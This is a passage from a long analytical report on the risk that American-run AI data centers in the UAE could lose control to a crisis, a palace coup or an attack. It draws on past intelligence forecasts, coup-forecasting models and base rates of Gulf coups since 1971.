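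American politics could make the UAE's position less secure. Members of both parties now want tighter chip controls. Before the midterm elections, Democrats promised that if they won Congress they would investigate whether an Abu Dhabi company's $500 million investment in the Trump family's crypto business had influenced chip approvals. Republicans suffered setbacks in those elections, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight.

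### A crisis over Taiwan, step by step

Suppose China ordered all ships bound for Taiwan to stop for inspection, and the US Navy began escorting them through.

**Washington asks the hosts to bar Chinese users.** OpenAI and Oracle could close Chinese accounts at Stargate without Emirati help, and the November rule already restricts large Chinese customers. Control would change only if the UAE ordered the companies to keep serving a Chinese customer and could enforce the order. That is unlikely at a campus reserved for American companies and approved cloud providers. Washington's request would matter more at data centers where G42 or Humain chooses the customers.

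The American military might want capacity at the campus reserved for intelligence analysis or planning. If OpenAI and Oracle agreed to sell it computing time, they would still be in control. If the US government ordered them to put military work first, the government would be deciding what ran on the machines, and control would have changed even though the same guards and engineers stayed. The order would take effect only if American emergency powers extended to computers in Abu Dhabi, or if the companies obeyed without challenging the order in court.

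**Beijing threatens to restrict trade.** China could buy less Emirati oil, but it would struggle to replace that oil while the closure of the Strait of Hormuz makes other Gulf oil hard to get. It could more easily withhold equipment, as it did with Nexperia's chips. Chinese companies supply the panels and batteries for the solar project that should start powering data centers in 2027. Such a threat would change control of the campus only if Beijing demanded a specific change there, such as the removal of the Americans, and the UAE feared losing Chinese trade more than losing American protection.

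If the UAE complied with Washington's demands, the operators would most likely stay, and the UAE would try to compensate China elsewhere. Control of the data center would change only if Washington also insisted that American officials decide who could enter the site, and Abu Dhabi agreed.

**The host stalls.** Emirati officials could promise a review and let weeks pass. Washington might respond by letting G42's approval lapse. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will also consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of its controls, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. These measures would stop new chips from arriving but leave the operators in place. If Washington went further and ordered American companies to leave, control of the cluster would pass to G42's staff, which is the outcome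 Washington was trying to prevent.

**The host restricts the American operator.** In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the UAE had told Washington not to launch strikes on Yemen or Iraq from Al Dhafra Air Base without advance notice. The Americans moved some aircraft to Qatar but kept the base. The UAE could similarly forbid Taiwan-related military work at the campus but allow commercial work. If the operators accepted, they would keep most of their control. If they refused, officials could close the gate or cut the power, but either step would mean a serious break with Washington.

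### Would dependence on American chips settle the choice?

No rival yet matches Nvidia's newest chips for training AI models, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals. War on the Rocks argues that dependence on American chips and cloud software gives Washington "real veto power" over its Gulf partners, though it calls this leverage fragile. But Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, told EnterpriseAM that American cloud companies and the Gulf depend on each other, so he finds it hard to imagine Washington fully reversing its policy.

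RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* instead describes many Gulf governments as preferring to balance relations with the United States and China. China can offer them Huawei's cloud services and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in many cases on Nvidia chips. If OpenAI left Abu Dhabi, G42 could load Chinese models onto the machines that remained, so a host that needs American chips may not need American operators.

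American demands may already have pushed some customers toward China. War on the Rocks argues that proposed reporting requirements for foreign customers training large models on American clouds made Huawei's Saudi cloud region more attractive. But it concedes that no mass move by customers had been documented, so the evidence of a backlash is weak.

The UAE has sometimes given way to US pressure. It stopped work at one port site and changed one company's suppliers, but it would not replace the Chinese equipment in its national phone network. If that pattern holds, it would probably agree to bar Chinese customers from American-run data centers but resist an open-ended demand to support a war over Taiwan.

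The UAE's need for chips would also protect the operators less in a Taiwan crisis than in peacetime, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. If a blockade stopped production, Washington would have few new chips to offer or withhold, and those already in Abu Dhabi would become far more valuable. The UAE would lose less by taking them, though Washington would also try harder to keep them. The UAE would still need American interceptors against Iran's missiles, and that need would probably protect the operators better than its need for chips.

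## How much warning there was and how well coups can be forecast

A crisis over Taiwan would probably build up in public, which might give the operators in Abu Dhabi days or weeks to protect their staff and models. Past coups, collapses and invasions often gave less time. Sometimes there was no usable sign. In other cases analysts misread the signs, or officials understood a warning but did not act on it.

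### Official forecasts and what followed

In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even 'prerevolutionary' situation." A month later the American military's Defense Intelligence Agency thought the shah would probably stay in power for another ten years. Lim quotes both judgments in *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*. The shah's last government fell in February 1979.

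The DIA also misjudged Iraq. On July 20, 1990, it judged that Iraq was "unlikely to use significant force against Kuwait," according to the agency's chronology on the Federation of American Scientists website. Iraq invaded 13 days later.

In Afghanistan and Syria, officials expected a collapse but not its speed. On August 11, 2021, Reuters reported an American intelligence estimate that the Taliban could take Kabul within 90 days, and they took it four days later. In Syria, rebels launched an offensive on November 27, 2024. Around December 7, American officials told reporters that President Bashar al-Assad could lose power within about a week, and Damascus fell on December 8.

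| Event | Assessment | Date of assessment | Days before the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of the shah's last government, February 11, 1979 | CIA: no revolutionary situation | August 1978 | 164 to 194 |
| Same | CIA: the shah's chances much reduced | November 9, 1978 | 94 |
| Invasion of Kuwait, August 2, 1990 | DIA: significant force unlikely | July 20, 1990 | 13 |
| Same | DIA: invasion imminent | August 1, 1990 | 1 |
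| Fall of Kabul, August 15, 2021 | American intelligence: possible within 90 days | Reported August 11, 2021 | 4 |
| Fall of Damascus, December 8, 2024 | American officials: possible within about a week | Reported around December 7, 2024 | About 1 |

Warning time could be longer than these intervals, because a company could reasonably have acted before the last official forecast. The Taliban took their first provincial capital nine days before Kabul fell. Aleppo, Syria's second city, fell about eight days before Damascus. But a company that relied on the 90-day estimate for Kabul would have had far less time than it expected. An army can dissolve quickly once its soldiers expect one another to stop fighting, so the pace of an enemy's advance is a poor guide to how long a government has left.

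### Iran: plenty of reports, wrong assumptions

After the shah fell, the CIA asked the political scientist Robert Jervis to find out what had gone wrong. Devlin and Jervis (1979), in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977*, thought analysts could hardly have recognized extreme danger much before September 1978. The analysts did not recognize it until early November.

The analysts' confidence rested on the assumptions that the opposition would split and that the shah would use force if the unrest became serious. Almost nothing short of a revolution could disprove either assumption. If the shah didn't crack down, he might still do so later, and analysts even took his restraint as a sign that the unrest wasn't serious. The assumptions also conflicted, since a crackdown would probably have united the opposition.

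The CIA's analysts had to report each day's events, and they wrote no paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown. In September the State Department drafted a paper with nearly that focus. It concluded that the shah was no longer in immediate danger but might not stay in power for another 18 to 24 months. He left the country less than four months later.

The analysts also knew too little about ordinary Iranians. They had few contacts outside the elite and did not know what the opposition leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, was telling his followers on tapes circulating in Iran. On October 27, less than three months before the shah left, President Carter's national security adviser was still asking who the opposition groups were, according to the CIA's *Meeting with Dr. Brzezinski, 27 October 1978* (1978). A separate CIA memo complained that long ties with Savak, the shah's secret police,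 had heavily influenced American intelligence.

An operator in Abu Dhabi could become dependent on its host in the same way. It would ask the Emirati security services about threats to the campus, but Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser, also controls the operator's landlord. He would have a stake in any family dispute over the succession.

The shah's cancer is the best example of a missing signal. Hardly anyone knew about it, and a State Department report two years before his exile described him as "in fine health." Byrne (2019), in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*, also found detailed reports on the religious opposition that may never have reached senior officials. Diplomats sent some of them in low-priority formats that top officials would not normally see. Demand for such reports was also low. An analyst told a congressional panel that "until recently, you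 couldn't give away intelligence on Iran," according to a 1979 news report reprinted in The Mossadegh Project's *Pointing the Finger* (2015).

On November 9 the CIA finally wrote that the shah had substantially reduced his chances of saving his dynasty. The American ambassador sent Washington a similar warning that day. The CIA's technicians abandoned the listening post at Behshahr 83 days later, apparently in a hurry. The agency may have made preparations that are still secret, but on the public record it made little use of its own analysts' warning.

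Devlin and Jervis warned against concluding too much from one failure. Some people who correctly predicted the shah's fall had probably predicted it before and been wrong. Devlin and Jervis suggested studying false alarms as well, to find out whether analysts tend to be too complacent.

### Kuwait: the right tanks, the wrong intentions

American analysts had much better information about Iraq. They had war-gamed an invasion of Kuwait, and from mid-July 1990 they watched Iraqi divisions move toward the border. On July 25 the DIA estimated that Iraq could occupy all of Kuwait in five days, but in the same report it called it "unlikely" that Iraq would use military pressure.

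The disagreement was over what Saddam Hussein intended. On July 19, the DIA's senior Middle East intelligence officer told his director that the Iraqi movements were "not a rehearsal." On July 27, he and other analysts told Kuwait's ambassador in Washington that Iraq was going to invade. Kuwait had partly stood down its forces the day before because oil talks seemed to be going well. The DIA wrote this chronology, so it may overstate how prominent the agency's correct warnings were at the time.

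Charles Allen, the CIA officer responsible for warning, also concluded about a week ahead that Iraq would invade Kuwait. He told Mitzel (*When Will We Listen?*, 1997) that he could not convince the Bush administration, which trusted Arab leaders who said Saddam was bluffing. Jordan's king and Egypt's president were still giving such assurances on July 31. Most governments believed that one Arab state would not invade another, although Britain had sent troops to Kuwait in 1961 because it feared an Iraqi invasion.

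Mitzel argues that Saddam's speeches alone were enough to show by July 17 that an invasion was almost certain. This matters for companies, which can read speeches but rarely see classified reports. But the argument depends heavily on hindsight. In April, Saddam had threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq, and Israeli intelligence took this as an attempt to deter Israel, not a plan to attack it. Anyone who treated all his threats as plans would have expected more wars than he started. The troop movements made the July speeches more credible, but a company without satellite images would have had trouble judging the size of those movements.

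The 1961 case also shows why the accuracy of warnings is hard to measure. Iraq did not invade after British troops arrived. The troops may have deterred an invasion, in which case the warning was correct, or Iraq may never have intended to invade.

### Warnings that officials read and set aside

Better analysis does not help if the people who receive it have reasons not to act. In 1990 American intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would probably break up within two years, but policymakers ignored the estimate (Treverton and Miles, *Unheeded Warning of War*, 2015).

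About two dozen staff at the American embassy in Kabul sent a dissent cable on July 13, 2021, warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Senior officials read it 33 days before the city fell. They sped up some flights for Afghans who had worked with the Americans but did not order a general evacuation, partly because they feared it would destroy confidence in the government.

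An operator in Abu Dhabi might hesitate for a similar reason. If OpenAI sent its engineers home during a rumored family dispute, Emirati officials could see it as a lack of confidence in them, and the company would have to explain itself if nothing happened. Executives could make it easier to act early by giving a named person the authority to order certain steps without first proving that a coup was coming.

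### The weeks before February 28, 2026

The war with Iran was easier to predict than the attacks on data centers. The United States sent two aircraft carriers toward the region in January and February 2026 while it was still negotiating with Iran. On February 27, the day before the attack, the American embassy in Israel let nonemergency staff leave. But there had been a false alarm in mid-January, when the United States reportedly moved some people out of its air base in Qatar and then let them return. A company that followed the military's example then would have evacuated its staff unnecessarily, six weeks before the war.

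Iran gave no comparable public sign that it would strike cloud data centers. It published its list of American technology sites on March 11, ten days after the first Amazon site burned. An operator could still have reasoned that Iran might attack American property near American bases. But nobody had clearly attacked data centers from the air before, so few customers would have paid to move because of that risk.

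Amazon does not appear to have told customers to move their work out of the Gulf before the drones hit. It confirmed the strikes almost 36 hours after the first one, in a post at 4:19 p.m. Pacific time on March 2, according to W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*. The next day it urged customers to "take action now" and move their work to other regions. Most customers therefore learned why they should move only after some of their systems had failed.

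### How forecasting models work

Statistical models avoid some of the problems in these cases because they treat every country alike and do not depend on what a friendly king says. Researchers build them by comparing countries that later became unstable with countries that did not, looking for differences that were visible before the instability began.

The best-known example comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) lists 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. These include civil wars, revolutions, state collapses and sharp moves from democracy to dictatorship. There was enough earlier data to study 117 of them.

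For each outbreak, the team randomly chose three stable countries from the same region as comparisons. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they compared its 1967 data with 1967 data from three African countries that stayed stable from 1965 to 1971. This matching kept the model's predictions from merely reflecting which regions and periods were more violent.

Four measures were enough to separate the two groups fairly well: the type of political system, infant mortality, conflict in at least four neighboring countries, and official discrimination against a minority. The political system mattered most, with the odds of instability more than 30 times as high in a partial democracy with bitterly divided factions as in a full autocracy with the same scores on the other measures. With data from two years earlier, the model correctly classified about 80% of outbreaks and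 82% of stable cases.

That test used the same cases the team had used to build the model. A harder test covered 1995 to 2004. For each year, the team fitted the model only to earlier data, ranked eligible countries by risk, and flagged the top fifth as high-risk.

| | Instability followed | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (top fifth) | 18 | 233 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 |

The model flagged 18 of 21 outbreaks (86%) and raised no alarm in 81% of the country-years without an outbreak. An outbreak followed about 7% of its alarms (18 of 251), compared with about 0.3% of the country-years without an alarm, so the ranking was informative even though most of the alarms were false.

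The test was also easier than a real forecast because the team had already used data from 1995 to 2003 to choose the four measures, and those data included most of the 21 outbreaks. Only four outbreaks were entirely new, and the model identified three of them.

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's accuracy peaked in the decade its creators had used to test it and then declined. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline. The causes of instability seem to change over time, so even a well-built model can become outdated.

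Newer models use simpler inputs or forecast over shorter periods. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) uses only three measures: type of government, infant mortality, and years since the last outbreak of instability. It has separate versions for forecasting one and two years ahead. CoupCast, a project of the One Earth Future foundation that ran until 2021, estimated the risk of a coup attempt each month and included data on individual leaders, such as their age and time in office.

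### Why family coups are harder to predict

Goldstone and colleagues did not try to forecast palace coups. When one prince replaces another, the country remains an absolute monarchy, so the change does not count as instability under their definition. Their list of instability episodes omits the Saudi takeover of 1964 and the Qatari one of 1995. It includes Oman from June 1970, but for a rebellion, not for the coup the following month.

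The model would probably rate today's UAE as very safe. Its political system resembles that of Saudi Arabia, which Goldstone and colleagues give as an example of a full autocracy, and its infant mortality is low. It has only two land neighbors, so the model's risk factor of conflict in four neighboring states can never apply to it. These are reasonable grounds for expecting no civil war, but they are almost no help in predicting whether Sheikh Khaled's uncles will accept him as ruler.

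Forecasters have more evidence for predicting military coups. There have been hundreds of attempts since 1950, many of them in poor countries with a recent history of coups. Officers planning a coup also have to recruit other officers and move troops, and each extra person might talk. Models still can't predict the date, but they can identify countries where coups are relatively common.

There have been too few palace coups in the Gulf to build a good statistical model of them. The plotters are also harder to spot, because a crown prince or national security adviser already has the offices, guards and access to television he would need. The American ambassador to Qatar said in an interview years later that Hamad had quarreled with his father before the 1995 coup, but published statistics would have shown little difference between Qatar in 1994 and 1995.

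A ruler's trip abroad is a possible warning sign, but a weak one, because rulers travel often. Ahmad and Khalifa of Qatar, Sheikh Sultan of Sharjah and Idris of Libya were all out of the country when their rivals moved against them. But if a ruler makes ten foreign trips a year and faces a 1% annual risk of a coup, one trip in a thousand would coincide with a coup, even if every coup happened during a trip.

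Contested successions are somewhat easier to anticipate than coups, because a ruler's age is public and his death often follows a known illness. Outsiders can therefore tell roughly when a dispute might start, but it is much harder to tell whether his relatives have already agreed on a successor.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A model can be right about most countries in most years and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds an alarm. Suppose that the risk of a coup is 1% a year. A model catches 80% of coups and wrongly flags 20% of quiet years. Over 10,000 state-years, the results would be:

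| | Coup | No coup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
| No alarm | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |

Only 80 of the 2,060 alarms, or 3.9%, come before a coup. Quiet years are so much more common than coup years that even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the model would have to flag fewer than 1% of quiet years while still catching 80% of coups.

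An alarm would still raise the estimated risk of a coup from 1% to 3.9%, and the absence of one would lower it to about 0.25%. An insurer could use these figures to set prices, and a company could use them to choose between two countries. But an alarm would be a poor reason to evacuate. After an alarm, an action that would save $1 billion in a coup is worth taking only if it costs less than about $39 million.

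Alarms are also likely to come in long runs, because infant mortality and political systems change slowly. A country might stay on the list for ten years in a row rather than appear in one year out of five. Managers who saw the same warning every January would probably start to ignore it.

Combining different kinds of evidence helps. If a second signal were equally accurate and independent of the first, two alarms together would mean a risk of about 14%, and three such alarms about 39%. But real signals are rarely independent. In July 1990 several governments thought Saddam was bluffing, but they were partly repeating one another's opinions, so their agreement added little evidence.

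USIP's *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* (2008) reports that some people wondered whether models with more than 80% accuracy should replace expert analysis. A model can help an operator decide whether to build in a country and how much insurance to buy, but only someone following events closely could notice that the guards at the gate had been replaced that morning.

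### What an operator could do with hours, days or months

How useful a short warning is depends on what the operator has to do with it.

| Action | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Close accounts and destroy the keys to encrypted data | Minutes to hours | Someone must have the authority to order it |
| Copy a model abroad | Less than an hour to several hours | A working outside connection |
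| Move customers' services abroad | Overnight if prepared, otherwise weeks or months | Backups, spare capacity and local law |
| Get staff out | Hours to days | Open airports and borders |
| Ship the chips out | Months | Transport, export rules and the host's permission |

If an operator has already encrypted everything on its machines, it can quickly make the data unreadable by destroying every copy of the key, without wiping each disk. In Kabul, the American embassy told staff to begin destroying sensitive papers and equipment on August 13, 2021, only two days before it moved to the airport. A data center should be able to erase its data faster than people can destroy paper, but the operator must first have a copy of anything it wants to keep.

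A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send a two-terabyte model (an invented but plausible size) abroad in under half an hour. Ten petabytes of customer or training data would take more than nine days, even at 100 gigabits per second. An operator would therefore be safer keeping copies abroad at all times than waiting for a warning.

Preparation makes a large difference when moving a live service, as Amazon's customers found. The March attacks disrupted Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company, but it moved to data centers elsewhere overnight. Others took much longer, and Amazon was still asking some customers to move elsewhere when a later attack disrupted its operations in Bahrain.

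At the end of April, two months after the first strikes, 37 Amazon services in the UAE were still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* quotes Amazon as still telling customers to move what they could reach and restore the rest from remote backups. Customers were responsible for making those backups, and more time could not help those whose only copy was in a damaged building.

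An AI company would also have to find enough chips. Careem could run on ordinary servers, which Amazon has in many countries. A Stargate customer might have to wait months for an equally large AI cluster, even if it had moved its model safely in an afternoon.

Staff can leave within hours while commercial flights are running, but a crisis can close the airport or the border with little notice. Employers in Kuwait had at most a week to get staff out after Iraq invaded. In Kabul, the United States and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people in about two weeks after the city fell, but they needed thousands of troops at the airport and the Taliban's cooperation. An operator with a few hundred foreign engineers should probably send some of them home at the first serious sign of trouble, since bringing them back after a false alarm is fairly cheap.

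Removing the chips would take far longer than most of these warnings allowed. At 20 racks a day, an optimistic rate for delicate equipment, removing the thousand or more racks of a 200 MW cluster would take at least 50 days, and the host would probably notice the trucks on the first day. The three months between the CIA's warning and the fall of the shah's last government might have been enough, and the nine months the Americans had at Wheelus certainly would have been. The last official forecasts for Kuwait, Kabul and Damascus would have left far too little time.

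A palace coup might give no warning, but the operator could still protect its data afterward. Engineers abroad could close accounts and destroy keys until the new ruler cut the connection. If he cut it before they acted, the data would be safe only if the cluster locked itself after losing contact.

Local law can also prevent a move abroad that is technically easy. Some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not legally send their data abroad in March 2026, so they had to wait for repairs, according to TeleGeography. A government could solve this by approving foreign backups in advance or by writing an emergency exception into its rules. The exception would have to take effect automatically, because the officials who would otherwise approve it might have just lost power.

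## What published assessments say and what past frequencies suggest

Research institutes in Washington and London have published several assessments of American AI data centers in the Gulf, mainly of the risks of theft, dependence and attack. None of the main assessments appears to discuss a coup, and none estimates how likely an operator is to lose a data center. Rough estimates are possible from the region's history since 1971, but they rest on very few events.

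### Theft, dependence and attack

The early warnings were mostly about China. Around the time of the 2024 US election, experts told the AI news site Transformer that China could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) more easily from a data center abroad. They also thought Gulf companies might smuggle chips to China or rent them to Chinese customers. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) lists similar risks and adds that undemocratic countries with plenty of money and energy could build more computing capacity than the United States.

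Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, warned that unlimited chip exports would leave a vital technology "at the whims of autocratic regimes." They were concerned that the present rulers' interests differ from America's. They did not discuss a hostile successor, who would make the same dependence more dangerous.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, came closest to discussing a seizure. They considered whether a state might pool several companies' chips to build one huge model, and thought that nationalizing and combining existing data centers "would not be straightforward." They recommended dividing the chips among companies to make it harder still. Dividing them would help less at Stargate UAE, where the American companies share a landlord, because someone seizing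 the campus would need more sets of passwords but would have to take only one site.

They also noted that AI chips last only three to five years, so Washington has leverage because it can threaten to refuse future export licenses. Their short lifespan also limits how long a captor could benefit from seized chips, though a few years might be enough.

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) compared countries that host a large share of the world's AI computing to OPEC members. They thought a country with even a single-digit share could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that computing offline. A Gulf government could make that threat against an American-run campus only if it could shut the campus down over the operator's objections, which would be a change of control.

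Governments may also have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). An order under those powers could achieve much of what a requisition would. Brookings left later papers, due over the following nine months, to assess the likelihood of each threat. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, helps fund the project, and Google has an interest in the findings because it builds data centers around the world.

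The warnings about attack proved the most accurate. In July 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis argued in the *Washington Post* that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical AI data centers (cited in Marks, *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*). Iranian drones hit Amazon facilities seven months later. In CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, published as the war approached, Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin listed data centers, their energy supplies and undersea cables as possible targets. They cited the 2019 drone attack that disrupted nearly half of Saudi oil production.

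After the strikes, RUSI analysts considered whether such attacks are legal. An army may lawfully attack a data center that does both civilian and military work, but only if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. Attackers can rarely judge this, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers and can move work between sites. For the same reason, an operator might struggle to convince Iran that its campus did no military work.

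| Assessment | Main risks | Closest it comes to a change of control | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, May 2025 | Dependence on autocratic hosts, leaks to China | Briefly mentions nationalization | A limited deal, with chips divided among companies and American firms involved as owners |
| CNAS, July 2025 | Smuggling, Chinese access, loss of America's lead | Nothing among its main concerns | Keep working with the UAE and Saudi Arabia under safeguards, but train the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies |
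| CSIS, early 2026 | Attack, cut cables, diversion of chips to China, dependence | Hosts setting the rules for how AI is used | Make Gulf computing a US security priority |
| RUSI, 2026 | Attack | Who should protect foreign-run sites | Find out which vital services depend on which data centers |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues, June 2026 | Chinese ties, surveillance, attack, regional instability | A host threatening to take computing offline | Rely mainly on a coalition of democracies |
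| Brookings, August 2026 | Theft and sabotage, local law, dependence, attack | Governments ordering companies to alter operations | Decide which work can run in which countries, and on what conditions |

The lack of attention to coups has several possible explanations, none of which shows that the risk is small. Analysts had a clear precedent for drone attacks, but no ruler of a Gulf state has lost power to a palace coup since 1995. Many of these analysts specialize in technology policy and advise American officials, who can change export rules but don't control the succession in Abu Dhabi. Institutes that want access to Gulf governments may also find it awkward to write about those governments being overthrown.

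### The case that the risk is manageable

Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026) gives the fullest argument against the pessimists. He says the Gulf still has the capital, cheap energy and location that attracted AI companies before the war. By his figures, 150 of Iran's 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of its 5,208 drones had hit something through May 6. He concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible."

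About 400 missiles and drones got through in less than ten weeks, by his figures. Two direct hits and a near miss were enough to damage three Amazon data centers. A 95% success rate may therefore be adequate for a country but too low for a particular campus without its own defenses. Soliman recommends considering such defenses, dispersed sites, backup power and stronger buildings.

Soliman also argues that Gulf governments reduce the risk to American companies by paying for much of the construction. This limits how much money the companies could lose, but it may weaken their control. At Stargate UAE, G42 pays for the buildings, so it already has staff who know the site and a claim to it.

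He compares the Gulf to Taiwan, where decades of Chinese threats did not stop the growth of the world's leading chip industry. Taiwan is good evidence that investors will tolerate a threat for a long time. But China has never invaded, so the comparison can't show how much those investors would keep if it did.

Soliman (2025) argued that if the United States turned the Gulf states away, China would quickly take its place. If he is right, the United States might reasonably accept a fairly large political risk. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had already responded to a version of this argument, noting that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for its own needs.

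*Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, predicted that most investors would continue to see the region's political risk as manageable. It called a complete shutdown of data centers unlikely and described Gulf ties to China as the more relevant long-term risk. DGA published it on March 10, in the second week of the war, before Amazon lost its whole cloud region in Bahrain.

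Commercial interests may affect some of these judgments. DGA sells advice on government relations, so it benefits when companies pursue complicated foreign projects. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* attributes the figure of 233 Gulf data centers, which Johnson's blog repeated without a source, to the research firm DC Byte. DC Byte's chief executive said the conflict had not revealed systemic weaknesses, but his firm sells information to the data center industry. Soliman works at the Middle East Institute, which has received money from Gulf governments, as have several other Washington institutes.

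The optimists and pessimists disagree about missiles and China, but both largely assume that the present ruling families will stay in power. Any estimate of the risk from a change of ruler therefore has to come from the historical record.

### Three base rates since 1971

Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE became independent in the second half of 1971. Counting them with Kuwait, Oman and Saudi Arabia from then until late 2026 gives six monarchies over 55 years, or 330 state-years.

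| Event | Cases | Rate per state per year | Chance in one state over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overthrow of the monarchy from within | None | Up to about 0.9% | Up to about 13% |
| Ruler deposed by relatives | Qatar 1972 and 1995 | 0.6% | 9% |
| Occupation by a foreign army | Kuwait 1990 | 0.3% | 4–5% |

The first row needs an upper bound because zero cases do not prove that the risk is zero. If the true rate were 0.9% a year, 330 independent state-years would still pass without an overthrow about 5% of the time. A higher rate would make the region's record harder to explain as luck, but the true rate could be far lower. Dividing three by the number of observations gives roughly the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three."

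The other two rates are 2/330 and 1/330, or about 0.6% and 0.3% a year. At 0.6% a year, the chance of a palace coup over 15 years is 1 − 0.994¹⁵, or about 9%.

### Which events belong in the count

Kuwait in 2006 is the hardest case to classify. Emir Jaber died that January, and his heir, Saad, succeeded him but seemed too ill to take the oath of office. The cabinet, led by his relative Sabah, asked parliament to remove him on health grounds. Parliament did so nine days into his reign, and Sabah became emir.

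It seems better to leave Saad's removal in Kuwait out of a count of coups. Relatives drove it, and one of them gained the throne, but his illness was real and Kuwait's succession law allowed parliament to remove an emir who was unfit to rule. A count of how often rulers lose power against the expected plan should include his removal.

A nephew shot and killed King Faisal of Saudi Arabia in 1975. The nephew does not seem to have been trying to take the throne, and the crown prince succeeded as planned, so this was an assassination rather than a coup.

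Replacing an heir is another complication, since it can count as a palace coup. Saudi Arabia's King Salman replaced his heir in 2015 and again in 2017, and Qatar's emir replaced his in 2003. Official accounts said some of these men stepped aside, and outsiders can't easily tell how freely they did so.

| What counts | Cases | Rate per state per year | Chance over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar 1972 and 1995 only | 2 | 0.6% | 9% |
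| Also Kuwait 2006 | 3 | 0.9% | 13% |
| Also the murder of King Faisal | 4 | 1.2% | 17% |
| Also the three replaced heirs | 7 | 2.1% | 28% |

The rate also depends on the starting date, and a shift of three years can nearly triple it. A count starting in January 1970 would include Oman's coup that July and give a rate of about 0.9%. A count starting in January 1973 would include only Qatar's 1995 coup and give a rate of 0.3%.

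Abu Dhabi's own history gives a much higher figure of about 3% a year, based on four cases since 1900. Relatives killed three of its rulers, or had them killed, between 1922 and 1928, and Zayed deposed his brother in 1966. But most of these cases date from the 1920s, when Abu Dhabi was a poor town without oil, ministries or a modern police force, and no coup has succeeded there for 60 years.

The count of occupations is easier to defend. Iran seized three islands that two emirates claimed, but this was just before the UAE was formed, and Iran did not occupy either emirate's mainland. Bahrain's government invited the troops who entered the country in 2011.

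These figures exclude failed coups, which could also endanger a campus, for example by cutting off the operator's access for days. In January 1972, a deposed ruler of Sharjah killed his successor in a failed attempt to return to power. Later coup attempts failed in Sharjah in 1987 and Qatar in 1996.

### How little the numbers can show

With only two coups, the statistical uncertainty is large even if nobody disputes the count. A standard 95% interval for the annual rate runs from about 0.07% to 2.2%, which implies a 1% to 28% chance of a coup over 15 years. A company could use the middle estimate of 9% in a planning exercise, but the data are too sparse to distinguish it reliably from 5% or 15%.

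The two cases are also connected, since the ruler deposed in 1995 had himself taken power in 1972. Both coups happening in Qatar could easily be chance, because two coups distributed at random among the six countries would occur in the same country one time in six. But Qatar's ruling family may have been more prone to coups. The other five countries have had none in 275 state-years, so by the rule of three the upper bound on their coup rate is about 1.1% a year.

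The 330 state-years also overstate the number of independent tests of whether a monarchy can survive. The six governments depend on the same oil market and largely on the same foreign protector, so one shock could threaten them all. In the extreme case where they always survived or fell together, the record would contain only 55 independent tests, and the upper bound on the annual probability of an overthrow would be more than 5% instead of 0.9%.

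The war is the biggest reason for caution, because it has weakened several things that helped these monarchies survive, including oil income and confidence in American protection. It began only nine months ago, so the record covers fewer than five state-years of it. Zero overthrows in that time would be unsurprising even if each monarchy's annual risk were now 10%.

The attacks on Amazon show how quickly a base rate can become useless. Soliman notes that Russia and Ukraine had already treated data centers as targets, but RUSI describes the Amazon strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. An analyst counting such attacks on February 27, 2026, would have found none, but by March 2 Iranian drones had damaged three of Amazon's sites. Marks's advice to design AI systems for a region that can become unstable overnight would have been more useful than the historical frequency.

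Because of these problems, the true risk could be higher or lower than the table suggests. The war may have raised it, while decades of practice at settling family disputes may have lowered it. Palace coups in the Gulf seem uncommon, but not so rare that the owner of a 15-year project can ignore them.

### A change of ruler is not a change of control

An operator's risk of losing its data center to a coup is lower than the base rate of coups, because a new ruler may keep the existing foreign partners. None of the six successful palace takeovers described above, from Saudi Arabia's in 1964 to its change of heir in 2017, led to the expulsion of the main foreign company.

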